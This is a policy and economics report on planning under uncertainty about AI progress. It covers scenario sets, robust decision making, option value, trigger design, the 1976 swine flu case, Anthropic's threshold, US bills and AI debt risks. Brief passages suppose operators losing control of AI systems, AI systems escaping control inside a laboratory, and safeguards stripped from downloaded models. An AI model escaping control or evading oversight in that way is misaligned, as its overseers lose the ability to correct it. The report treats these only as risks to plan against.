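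The most serious problem for rules without probabilities is deciding which columns belong in the table. If the government considers acceleration too far-fetched and deletes that column, maximin and minimax regret both switch to no preparation. Adding a column can matter as much. If the table includes a future in which a minister uses the full set of emergency powers to seize control of the state, with losses of 0, 20 and 500 for the three options, maximin switches from full to staged preparation. If the only addition is instead an extreme acceleration with losses of 1,000, 900 and 300, minimax regret switches from staged to full preparation. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, either future would change the expected losses by no more than $0.1 billion.

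Defenders of precaution require threats to be plausible. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that this requirement goes by several names, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement". A plausibility test excludes invented catastrophes, but it draws a sharp line, a fault it shares with the probability thresholds that philosophers use against Pascal's mugger.

### Government scenarios without likelihoods

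Governments usually describe the scenarios in the table's columns in words before they add numbers. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a detailed recent example. It starts from six "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a great deal for the future of AI and that nobody can predict well. Each has a scale from 1 to 5. The report combines them into five scenarios for 2030 and deliberately gives no likelihoods.

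| Scenario | Capability | Spread of access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Six scales with five steps each allow 15,625 combinations, most of which nobody will examine. For the first edition, in 2023, the researchers used only the two extremes of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. Removing the incoherent ones left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

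The scenarios show differences in danger that a single scale of progress, such as the OECD's, would not capture. AI progress slows after 2028 in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier. Defences mostly keep up with attackers in Slow Burn, but in Open Frontier anyone can download highly capable models and strip out their safeguards, criminals run cyberattacks that last for weeks, and operators occasionally lose control of their systems. A government could therefore still need its emergency plans even if AI progress plateaus.

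The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises. In backcasting, officials work backwards from a future they want to the steps that would lead there. In a stress test, they ask how a policy would perform in each scenario, who would gain or lose, and what they would have to change. In the third exercise, they test a plan against shocks, such as a safety check that fails because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose system across all its uses. The scenarios leave out any new action by the UK government so officials can add their own policy and see what difference it makes.

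Suppose British officials stress-test a power to halt training runs and withdraw dangerous models. In Slow Burn, they would rarely need it. In Augmented Growth, it could work well because allies share safety standards. In Open Frontier, withdrawing a model achieves little once people have copies on their own machines. In Take-Off, the most dangerous system belongs to an American public-private partnership, and Britain gets limited access months later. The power is therefore weakest in the two scenarios with the lowest security scores. The officials would learn this without estimating any probabilities, and could respond by spending more on cyber defence and seeking an agreement with Washington.

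However, no scenario in the set covers a plateau that begins in 2027, because even the lowest capability score describes systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026. Departments can widen this gap when they adapt the scenarios. The Department of Health and Social Care wanted to know how the health system would use advanced AI, so it took high capability as given and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That was reasonable for its question but would be risky for a budget. In the loss table above, deleting the stall column switches the minimax regret choice from staged to full preparation.

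*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, takes a similar approach with more narrative detail. It describes five scenarios that differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how many actors control it. Each has two endings. In the Plateau scenario, high-quality data runs short, investors lose interest, and the leading company stakes everything on one huge training run. In one ending, the run disappoints, AI shares collapse, and society gets time to adapt to cheap, useful tools. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and a wave of automated hacking follows. Supporting open models would look wise if the run disappoints but reckless if it succeeds.

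By the end of 2026, there was some evidence about which scenario was closer to the truth, and a planner who still gave the two equal attention would be ignoring it. In the study's Plateau scenario, progress has flattened by late 2026, but the best models actually set records that November. In its Take-off scenario, AI has made overall innovation at the leading companies 1.5 times as fast by the middle of 2026. The AI Futures Project's estimate for November was 1.7.

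### Looking for the conditions under which a plan fails

Scenario planning explores many futures, but a government may also need to examine one plan closely. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends writing a plausible, concrete story in which the proposal makes the world better, and asking at each step what would happen next and whether anyone would have a reason to act differently. For instance, someone who wants to "beat China" to advanced AI has to explain what the winner would do with a one-year lead, and someone proposing a retraining programme has to name jobs that the same AI could not soon do too.

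The group applied the method to its own plans. It wanted a story in which the United States and China agreed to pause development before AI could outperform the best programmers. While writing it, the group realised that neither country could check the other's compliance without technology that did not yet exist. It gave the story an earlier crash programme to develop that technology, and changed its real policy priorities to match.

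The method suits grand plans better than small improvements. The AI Futures Project criticises laws that make developers liable for harm, because in its main scenario a company racing a Chinese rival would hardly think about lawsuits. Such laws might still prevent many lesser harms, and the group accepts that a modest measure can be worthwhile without changing the final outcome. It also warns that writers may become too attached to one story. Because a story has to follow a single path, readers can't tell which steps the author considers nearly certain and which are guesses.

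Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the American research organisation RAND, automates part of this search. An analyst starts with a proposed plan and a computer model of how it would perform. She runs the model thousands of times with different assumptions and marks the runs in which the plan fails. A statistical program then looks for a simple description of the conditions those runs share, which officials can use to improve the plan or compare it with an alternative. Steel lists a closely related method, robust adaptive planning, among the ideas that philosophers have connected with the precautionary principle.

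The loss table is simple enough to do this by hand. If progress accelerates, staged preparation costs $10 billion and prevents two-thirds of a $300 billion loss, while full preparation costs $60 billion and prevents all of it. Let L be the loss without preparation and s the share that staged preparation prevents. Suppose officials count the staged plan as a failure if it loses over $100 billion more than the full one. It then fails when

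(1 − s)·L > 150

If the staged plan prevents two-thirds of the loss, it fails only when L is above $450 billion. If it prevents half, it fails whenever L is above $300 billion, the figure in the table. The officials should therefore find out how much damage the staged measures would prevent, which they can investigate by running exercises with hospitals and power companies. They can also look for cheap ways to raise s before they pay for the full plan.

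The method still depends on judgment, because the analyst chooses the model, the range of each assumption and the definition of failure. Failure in 30 percent of the runs does not mean the plan has a 30 percent chance of failing, since she could double the figure by including more extreme values. A danger missing from the model will not appear in the results, however many times she runs it.

### For and against leaving probabilities out

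The Government Office for Science defends leaving probabilities out of its scenarios by arguing that AI involves deep uncertainty, which more data or calculation cannot resolve. The record of forecasting gives this some support. A ministry that relied on the AI Futures Project's model in August 2026 and dropped every scenario below 5 percent would have had no plan for the pace of progress the group reported in November. Leaving out probabilities also helps departments work together, because officials from the Treasury, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence can test their policies against the same five scenarios without first agreeing on the odds. Nor can anyone dismiss an uncomfortable scenario by citing its low probability.

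A government with a limited budget has to decide which scenario to prepare for first, and a list without likelihoods does not help it choose. Officials may treat the scenarios as equally important. Two of the five UK scenarios involve slower progress, two involve continued progress and one involves a take-off, so equal weights would imply a 40 percent chance of slower progress, 40 percent of continued progress and 20 percent of a take-off. Those figures come only from how the researchers divided up the future. In the loss table, equal weights for the three columns favour staged preparation, with an expected loss of $45 billion against about $57 billion for full preparation. If acceleration is split into two scenarios with the same losses and all four get equal weight, full preparation has the lower expected loss, at $57.5 billion against $61.25 billion for staged preparation.

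Scenarios written without numerical probabilities can still express judgments of likelihood. The Government Office for Science calls its scenarios plausible and states that AI capabilities "will continue to increase". The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes futures without disruption as "unlikely". Readers cannot test these words against events as they could test a number, and one official may take "unlikely" to mean 30 percent while another takes it to mean 3 percent.

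Scenarios are most useful for designing options and finding their weak points. A planner can then use break-even probabilities to choose between the options. In the loss table, staged preparation is the best choice unless the chance of acceleration is below 3 percent or above 43 percent. An estimate below 3 percent is hard to defend after the results of November 2026. The most bullish forecasters put the chance above 43 percent, and the government would need to examine their evidence before rejecting full preparation.

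## Deciding when to act: waiting, staged measures and triggers

A government or firm can often wait a year and decide on a measure with better evidence, but a break-even probability is calculated as if the choice were to act now or never. Whether a government or firm should wait depends on what it expects to learn and what it could lose in the meantime.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the choice between developing wild land and preserving it. A planner can postpone building on a valley but can't undo it. Arrow and Fisher showed that a planner who expects to learn more should therefore give preservation extra weight, even if she is indifferent to risk. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that commits money it can't recover gives up the chance to see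 how the market develops before deciding, and it should count that lost chance as a cost of the project. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value".

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI project costs 100. It returns 160 if scaling continues, which has an 80 percent chance, and 20 if scaling stalls. Going ahead now is worth

0.8 × 160 + 0.2 × 20 − 100 = 32

If the firm will know in a year whether scaling has stalled, it can wait and invest only if it has not. At a discount rate of 10 percent, waiting is worth

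0.8 × (160 − 100)/1.1 = 43.6

The firm should therefore wait, although the project is already profitable. Waiting avoids a 20 percent chance of losing 80, an expected loss of 16. It also delays the expected gain of 48 by a year, which costs 4.4. The difference, 11.6, is the option value.

Delay can also reduce the return, for example if a rival wins some of the customers. If the return falls by a tenth, from 160 to 144, waiting is worth 32, the same as investing now. If the return falls further, the firm should invest now.

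The firm might also be able to pay for a test of whether scaling will continue. With a perfect test, it would expect to make 48 today instead of 32, so the test is worth up to 16. A less accurate test can be worth nothing, because its result may not change the firm's decision. The project breaks even when continued scaling has a 57 percent chance. If a test that is right 70 percent of the time predicts a stall, the chance of continued scaling falls from 80 to 63 percent, and the firm would still invest. If the test is right 90 percent of the time, the chance falls to 31 percent and the firm would hold back, which makes the test worth 9.6. A ministry that wants another study of AI progress should first ask which results would change its decision.

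### When waiting loses

Arrow and Fisher's argument favours waiting when an action is hard to undo and acting when the harm is hard to undo. It also assumes that the information gained by waiting will arrive in time to use. A government that waits to see AI progress accelerate before creating emergency powers may no longer have time to create them.

Suppose that a $10 billion programme would prevent a $200 billion loss that has a 10 percent chance of occurring. Preparing now is worth 0.1 × 200 − 10, or $10 billion. If the government waits for a warning, it spends the money only when the danger is real, but it prevents the loss only if the warning comes early enough. Let w be the chance that a real danger gives such an early warning. Ignoring false alarms, waiting is worth 0.1 × w × (200 − 10), or 19w, so it beats preparing now only if w is above 53 percent. This threshold rises as the loss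 becomes more likely, and reaches 88 percent when the loss has a 30 percent chance.

The government can also start by funding the parts of the programme that take a long time to prepare. Suppose that $2 billion pays for the law, the staff and the testing equipment, and that having these ready raises w from 40 to 90 percent. The government would spend the other $8 billion only after a warning. This staged plan is worth 0.1 × 0.9 × (200 − 8) − 2, or about $15.3 billion, compared with $10 billion for preparing fully now and $7.6 billion for waiting.

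In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that governments can wait for evidence of job losses before paying out more support to workers. However, retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work, so governments have to build them beforehand.

### How to design a trigger

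A staged plan needs a trigger, which is an observation that people agree in advance will set off a particular action. Whoever designs a trigger has to decide what to measure, who will measure it, what action will follow and how to reverse it.

Sarma and colleagues recommend using different evidence for different policies. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Labour policy can respond to measured changes in jobs and wages. They suggest revising long timelines if, among other signs, an AI system completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself. Models could already complete week-long tasks by November 2026.

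The trigger must also go off early enough. If a capability doubles every d months and the response takes T months, then

trigger level = danger level ÷ 2^(T/d)

If the capability doubles every four months and the response takes 18 months to prepare, the capability will double four and a half times before the response is ready, so the trigger must be set a factor of about 23 below the danger level. The table gives the corresponding factor for other cases.

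| Doubling time | 6-month response | 18-month response |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 3.2 | 32 |
| 4 months | 2.8 | 23 |
| 7 months | 1.8 | 5.9 |

Suppose AI becomes dangerous in some field once it can complete tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. If the government needs 18 months to prepare its response, it would have to start when AI can complete tasks of about seven hours. METR's estimates passed that level between December 2025 and February 2026. If the government started only in December 2026, and task lengths kept doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach the danger level in mid-2027, about a year before the response was ready. Cutting the response time to six months would close most of that gap, so speeding up the response may help more than improving the forecast.

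The response time includes the months that officials spend measuring, arguing and deciding. If this takes five months, the factor of 23 becomes 54. Measurement error also matters, because METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covered more than 14 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. A government that is more worried about a missed alarm than a false one could act when the top of the interval reaches the trigger, without waiting for the central estimate to reach it.

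Developers have the best data for measuring whether a trigger has been met, but they also have a reason to avoid setting off one that would cost them money. An outside evaluator has less reason to bias the result, but needs access to models before release. Whoever runs the tests should keep them secret and replace them often, because developers can train for a known test.

Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People disagree at the time about what a milestone means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee. The RAND team would therefore use indicators to structure regular reviews, without committing to specific responses. That is sensible for a drastic step such as halting a training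 run. But a review can become another way to put off a decision, so steps that are easy to take and undo should follow automatically when an indicator is met, and harder ones should at least have a deadline for deciding.

An emergency measure without an end date may outlast the emergency. The simplest safeguard is to let the measure expire unless someone shows that it is still necessary. The next table shows an example pair of triggers for a government, with invented thresholds.

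| | Acceleration | Plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | A model completes half of a secret set of week-long hacking exercises | The best score rises by less than five points in two years |
| Who measures | A public testing institute with access before release | The same institute |
| Action | Hospitals and power companies move to emergency patching; ministers decide within 30 days whether to restrict the model | Parliament reviews the emergency powers; the agency keeps only a core staff |
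| Reversal | The measures lapse after 180 days unless new exercises confirm the result | The agency rehires if the score rises ten points in six months |

The institute would have to keep adding harder exercises, because once models solve all the existing ones, the score stops rising and rapid progress would look like a plateau.

### False alarms and missed alarms

A more sensitive trigger catches more real dangers but causes more false alarms. Suppose an acceleration has a 10 percent chance of happening. A sensitive trigger would catch 95 percent of real accelerations and give a false alarm in 40 percent of cases where no acceleration occurs. A strict trigger would catch 70 percent and give a false alarm in 5 percent. If a missed acceleration costs $100 billion and a false alarm $5 billion, the expected cost is $2.3 billion for the sensitive trigger and $3.2 billion for the strict one. The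 strict trigger becomes cheaper when a false alarm costs more than about $8 billion.

Nearly four out of five alarms from the sensitive trigger would be false. That may be acceptable if each one leads only to extra patching and a meeting. But people who have sat through several false alarms may ignore the next alarm. Any estimate of the harm from false alarms should include this loss of trust, even though it is hard to measure.

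### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

Early in 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a flu virus that seemed related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. A dozen others fell ill, and blood tests suggested that the virus had infected more than 200. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a $135 million plan to vaccinate every American. Vaccinations began in October, but the pandemic never came. In December, after more than 40 million people had been vaccinated, the government stopped the campaign because of reports linking the vaccine to Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. Later studies estimated about one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations.

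The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg examined the episode for the health secretary in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). One of their main criticisms was that officials had decided more in March than they needed to. The government had to order the vaccine early because manufacturers needed months to make it, but it could have decided later whether to vaccinate people. Officials also made no plan for reconsidering if the virus failed to spread. Russell Alexander, a public health expert on the advisory committee, had asked at what point they would stop and stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, but the government never adopted such a trigger.

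A serious argument against stockpiling was that flu might spread faster than clinics could vaccinate. The campaign's pace supports this, since it vaccinated 40 million people in 11 weeks and would have needed about a year to vaccinate the whole country at that rate.

Vaccinating people could have been the right decision even though no pandemic came. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 500,000 Americans and the vaccine would have saved half of them. Vaccinating 200 million people would cause about 2,000 cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome and, if one patient in 20 died, 100 deaths. On these assumptions, the vaccine would, on average, prevent more deaths than it caused if the chance of a pandemic exceeded 0.04 percent. Officials could not have made this calculation in March, because nobody knew about the side effect. But they could have set a date for reviewing the plan, such as the end of the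 southern hemisphere's winter, which passed without an outbreak.

Sarma and colleagues warn that people overlook the downsides of preparing too much for AI because they are often diffuse and delayed. The downsides of the 1976 swine flu vaccination program, however, were reported on the evening news. A government preparing for an acceleration in AI could face similar publicity if it used its emergency powers early and nothing happened. It can reduce that risk by deciding whether to create the powers separately from whether to use them, as Neustadt and Fineberg would have done with making the vaccine and injecting it.

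### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a trigger for acceleration, and the company recently changed its position on whether it had been met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the company's stock market filing. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

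The policy allows this because its threshold requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress. Including expectations addresses the lead-time problem, because the research behind faster progress is already complete by the time benchmarks show it, and a company that waits for benchmark results responds late. A threshold based only on observation would also have been hard to apply. The August risk report put the speed-up at less than double, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the unredacted version. The margin of error in METR's later estimate is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

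Relying on expectations makes the decision harder to check. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. Its redactions also prevented METR from publishing forecasts for those models. Outsiders therefore will not be able to tell whether the forecasts came true, and so whether the alarm was false.

Meeting the threshold leads to moderate actions. As Zinner describes them, Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for threats from insiders ("humans as well as AI systems themselves"), do more security research, systematically test its models' alignment and have outside reviewers examine its reports. The policy also recommends more demanding steps for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to taking those alone. The actions it plans for itself would be useful even if the acceleration never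 came, so meeting the threshold early does little harm. But because those actions are moderate, meeting it also guarantees much less protection than the word "threshold" may suggest.

Three weeks later, Anthropic announced its six-week training delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may be a large sacrifice for one company, but it gives a government little extra time. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 30 percent in six weeks.

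### Emergency orders and the bills before Congress

In June 2026, a US government directive suspended foreign access to two AI models. An order like this can take effect quickly and is easy to reverse, because a developer that runs a model on its own computers can close accounts and reopen them. Such an order cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. It affects defenders as well as attackers, since a foreign electricity company that uses the model to find flaws in its software loses access too. Governments outside the United States should therefore include a sudden loss of access in their scenarios.

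By December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, power to block a release and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
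| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest to address acceleration. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities or of the resources behind them. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, also includes speed limits on self-improving AI among its five principles for legislation.

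However, most of the draft's measures would start only 18 months after it passed. If Congress took six months to pass it, they would begin two years after the draft appeared. A capability that doubles every four months would have grown 64-fold by then. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, which covers part of the gap. But the evaluators who could tell the Secretary when to halt a model might not arrive until much later. In the meantime, the Secretary could get some information from the external safety auditors whom the White House has told developers to hire by December 31.

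The delay has some value because it gives the regulator time to recruit staff and write standards, and if progress stalled, Congress could amend the law before the expensive parts began. But it would be better to start the evaluations at once and leave the standards for later, because evaluations take time to develop and would inform every later decision.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress shows how a standard of proof can work like a late trigger. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials have to wait until a catastrophe is imminent, the trigger is set at the danger level, and only an almost instant response would work. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’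 approach* that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The high standard would prevent many false alarms, but officials would also fail to act on more real dangers.

### Early preparation or resilience

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the strongest case for acting before any trigger is met. They estimate that the total research effort AI can supply is growing more than 500 times as fast as human research effort. Once the two are similar in size, they expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

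Human decisions would not speed up as much. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days. At ten times the speed, it would have lasted 31 hours, and Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been far riskier. Institutions can be slow even when they try to hurry. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on a Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly in part because it had to announce such meetings 15 days ahead.

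MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that these problems can't all be left to the advanced AI that causes them, because some will arrive before AI is able to solve them and some solutions work only in advance. For example, rivals may agree to share power while none of them knows who will win, but the winner has little reason to agree afterwards.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are less worried about being overtaken. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume it leads to superintelligence. They expect AI's effects to depend mostly on how quickly people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks a computer can check and on open-ended ones. They call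 for institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that events will outrun slow institutions, while Kapoor and colleagues expect slow organisations to delay AI's effects. Which view is right may depend on the kind of harm. A hospital that takes five years to adopt AI delays both the benefits and the job losses, but it does not delay a criminal who uses AI to attack it, and may even help him if it is also slow to update its software. The case for early preparation is therefore stronger for misuse and for AI systems that escape control inside a laboratory, since neither depends on wide adoption, than for job losses, where governments are more likely to have time to watch what happens and adjust.

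### Measures that suit both views

Some measures make sense on either view. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to remove the bureaucratic obstacles to using advanced AI, which would also be part of the institutional reform Kapoor and colleagues call for. Staff who can test AI systems and stronger defences make society more resilient and also help it respond faster if AI progress accelerates. The budgets in the table are invented.

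| Measure | What it adds if progress accelerates | What it costs if progress stalls |
|---|---|---|
| 300 government staff who can test AI models | Earlier warning and a faster response | $90 million a year, at $300,000 each. They could still test existing models, which become cheaper to misuse |
| Cyber defence for hospitals, power grids and businesses | Less damage from attacks that nobody predicted | $3 billion a year, which it would still earn back if it cut cybercrime losses by a tenth |
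| Simpler rules for using AI in government | Officials can analyse events and act faster | $50 million to rewrite rules and train staff, plus any money spent on tools that disappoint |
| Benefit systems that can expand quickly | Help reaches people soon after they lose their jobs | $200 million a year for upkeep, with no extra payments unless unemployment rises |

The two views differ more on measures that help only if progress is very fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and to start designing laws on the rights of digital beings and on property in space. If progress stalled, countries would have paid for factories in expensive places, and legislators might have created rights and precedents for technologies that never arrived. Governments can reduce the legal risk by assigning a few lawyers to draft the rules now and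 legislating only after a trigger is met. But chip factories take years to build, so a government that waits for a trigger before starting one may get its first chips after the danger has passed.

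## Investing when scaling might stop

A firm that has borrowed to build a data centre has already bet on scaling. If progress stops, the losses could pass from the firm to its lenders, then to the savers whose pensions hold the debt, and eventually to taxpayers.

### From a plateau to a credit squeeze

Investors value a data centre by the rent they expect it to earn. Suppose, with invented figures, that they expect one to earn $3 billion a year for five years and want a 10 percent return. It is worth $11.4 billion, so a bank is willing to lend $8 billion against it. If a plateau in scaling then cuts expected rents by 40 percent, the same data centre is worth $6.8 billion, less than the loan. The bank refuses to renew the loan, and the data centre's owner cancels its next order of chips. Other owners who need cash sell their data centres, which pushes prices down further.

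The drop in spending then slows AI progress. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, if hardware spending merely stopped growing, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of about elevenfold. A credit squeeze would therefore slow scaling without ending it, but slower progress could lead investors to cut their revenue forecasts again.

Some of the loss would reach the companies that sold the chips. *Heavyweight Fed Report* (Fan, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the Federal Reserve's November review of the financial system, explains that chip makers often guarantee the future value of their chips so that smaller companies can borrow against them. If a chip maker has guaranteed $5 billion and the chips now fetch only $2 billion, it owes the lender $3 billion just as customers stop ordering its chips. Chip makers and large cloud companies also buy shares in their customers, an arrangement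 known as circular financing, and those shares would lose value at the same time.

### Capability and finance can stall separately

AI companies could keep growing for years after their models stopped improving, because most organisations take a long time to change how they work. But the computing cost of a fixed workload has been falling at least fourfold a year. At that rate, customers would have to run at least four times as much work each year to keep their spending on compute from falling. The leading AI companies' revenue grew faster than that in 2025, but they were selling better models every few months.

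A plateau would also let competitors catch up and charge less, which would be good for users but bad for anyone who borrowed expecting high prices. In July 2026, the price of insurance against a default by the software and cloud company Oracle reached a record. Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026) links the rise to traders' worries that cheap Chinese models would make it less profitable to rent out computing power. (Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest cloud data centres.) Traders had these worries even while the best models were improving quickly.

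Finance can become scarce for reasons that have even less to do with AI. Banks struggled that autumn to sell on a loan of about $18 billion for an Oracle data-centre project in New Mexico. Wu (2026), in *AI Debt Market Freezes*, reports that the loan was quoted at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar in September, which implied a loss of $1.6 billion to $2 billion. Investors worried about construction delays, Oracle's growing debt and the project's power supply.

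A firm that watched only capability scores would have missed all of this. It also needs to follow rents, loan terms and its customers' finances, since a customer with excellent models can still run out of money. The Stack reports that the rating agency S&P Global, which cut Oracle's rating in July to one level above junk, warned that demand could reverse if the leading model developers failed to raise outside funds.

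### Spending, revenue and debt in late 2026

The research firm Gartner (2026) calculates that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their announced investments and financing costs and earn a 12 percent return. It forecasts at most $3.6 trillion in related revenue, as Dina (2026) reports in *AI infrastructure spending*. Gartner expects nearly $1 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. If spending continues at its current pace, owners may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of assets by the end of 2030.

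Forecasters have underestimated AI revenue before. The three companies in the AI Digest survey earned 1.9 times the median forecast for 2025. If Gartner's forecast is too low by the same factor, revenue will be $6.8 trillion, still $1.7 trillion short. Part of the gap comes from timing, because a data centre that opens in 2029 has little time to earn anything by 2030. Joshua Hong reports in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (2026) that Gartner expects the 12 percent return no earlier than the end of 2032, which helps only owners who can keep paying their lenders until then.

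Gartner expects more than 80 percent of "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power, to lose their independence by 2030. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, by contrast, have other businesses to support them. Gartner's warning is about spending that outruns revenue, so it could come true even if models kept improving.

Much of the money is now borrowed. *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk* (Eufinger and Sakasai, 2026) reports that the five biggest American hyperscalers issued over $100 billion of bonds in 2025, more than three times their average for the previous five years. The table shows the size of the obligations by late 2026. The Federal Reserve's figures come from *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and the Bank of England's from *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (Morningstar, 2026).

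| Measure | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Debt issued for advanced computing in 2026, up to October | Over $680 billion, against $130 billion in all of 2023 | Federal Reserve |
| Debt on the books of the seven largest AI companies by the end of 2026 | Over $800 billion (expected) | Federal Reserve governor |
| The seven companies' future leases, purchase contracts and guarantees | Over $3 trillion | Federal Reserve |
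| Hyperscalers' debt and other commitments combined | Over $4 trillion | Bank of England |
| Lending and other exposure of the largest US banks to technology firms, data centres, private credit and utilities | Close to $1 trillion | Federal Reserve |

These amounts overlap, so adding them up would count some obligations twice. The $3 trillion is also not a forecast of losses, because it includes rent for buildings that the companies may use profitably for years, and the Federal Reserve has not discounted payments due far in the future. But a company that signs a "take-or-pay" contract must pay for the computing power even if it doesn't need it, so in a plateau the contract would be as hard to escape as a loan.

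Lenders became more cautious over the summer. Global issuance of AI-related debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, and no AI company sold an investment-grade bond in the American market that month. *AI Bond Issuance Suddenly Brakes in September*, Gao's Chinese-language summary of Morgan Stanley research, attributes the fall to companies having borrowed early in the year, permit problems and political opposition facing data centres, and higher interest rates. Morgan Stanley called it a pause and expected borrowing to recover in the fourth quarter.

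In one week in late October, SpaceX closed $40 billion of debt financing and Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives a total for the year that is $133 billion above Morgan Stanley's estimate for the first nine months. If the two estimates cover the same kinds of debt, which is uncertain, companies borrowed more per month in October and November than they did on average earlier in the year.

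Weaker borrowers still had to pay more. According to Creditflux, the extra interest that lenders demand on AI data-centre debt had risen by more than a percentage point since June, which adds $80 million a year to the cost of an $8 billion loan. Shares in CoreWeave, a heavily indebted neocloud, tumbled in October and the cost of insuring its debt surged. Its chief executive said its backlog of contracts was more than enough to cover its debts.

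A bond's yield gives a rough idea of the default risk that lenders see. Suppose a neocloud's one-year bond yields 15 percent, a government bond yields 5 percent, and lenders would recover 40 cents per dollar lent after a default. The two bonds have the same expected return when the chance of default p satisfies

(1 − p) × 1.15 + p × 0.40 = 1.05

which gives a p of about 13 percent. At that rate, the chance of a default within five years is about half. The true probability is probably lower, since lenders also want a reward for bearing the risk.

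The strongest companies look much safer. Gao reports that the highest-rated hyperscalers have more cash than debt. Ma (2026) notes in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* that Anthropic had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) that the company then sold about $81 billion of shares. Shareholders can lose everything in a plateau, but they can't force the company into bankruptcy by demanding their money back. But Alphabet's cash flow became more negative in the third quarter, and its shares fell about 12 percent in their worst day on record.

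### What central banks and the IMF expect

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one part of the financial system is more likely to spread to others. In the week before the report came out, companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in market value. Prices partly recovered, and other markets were little affected.

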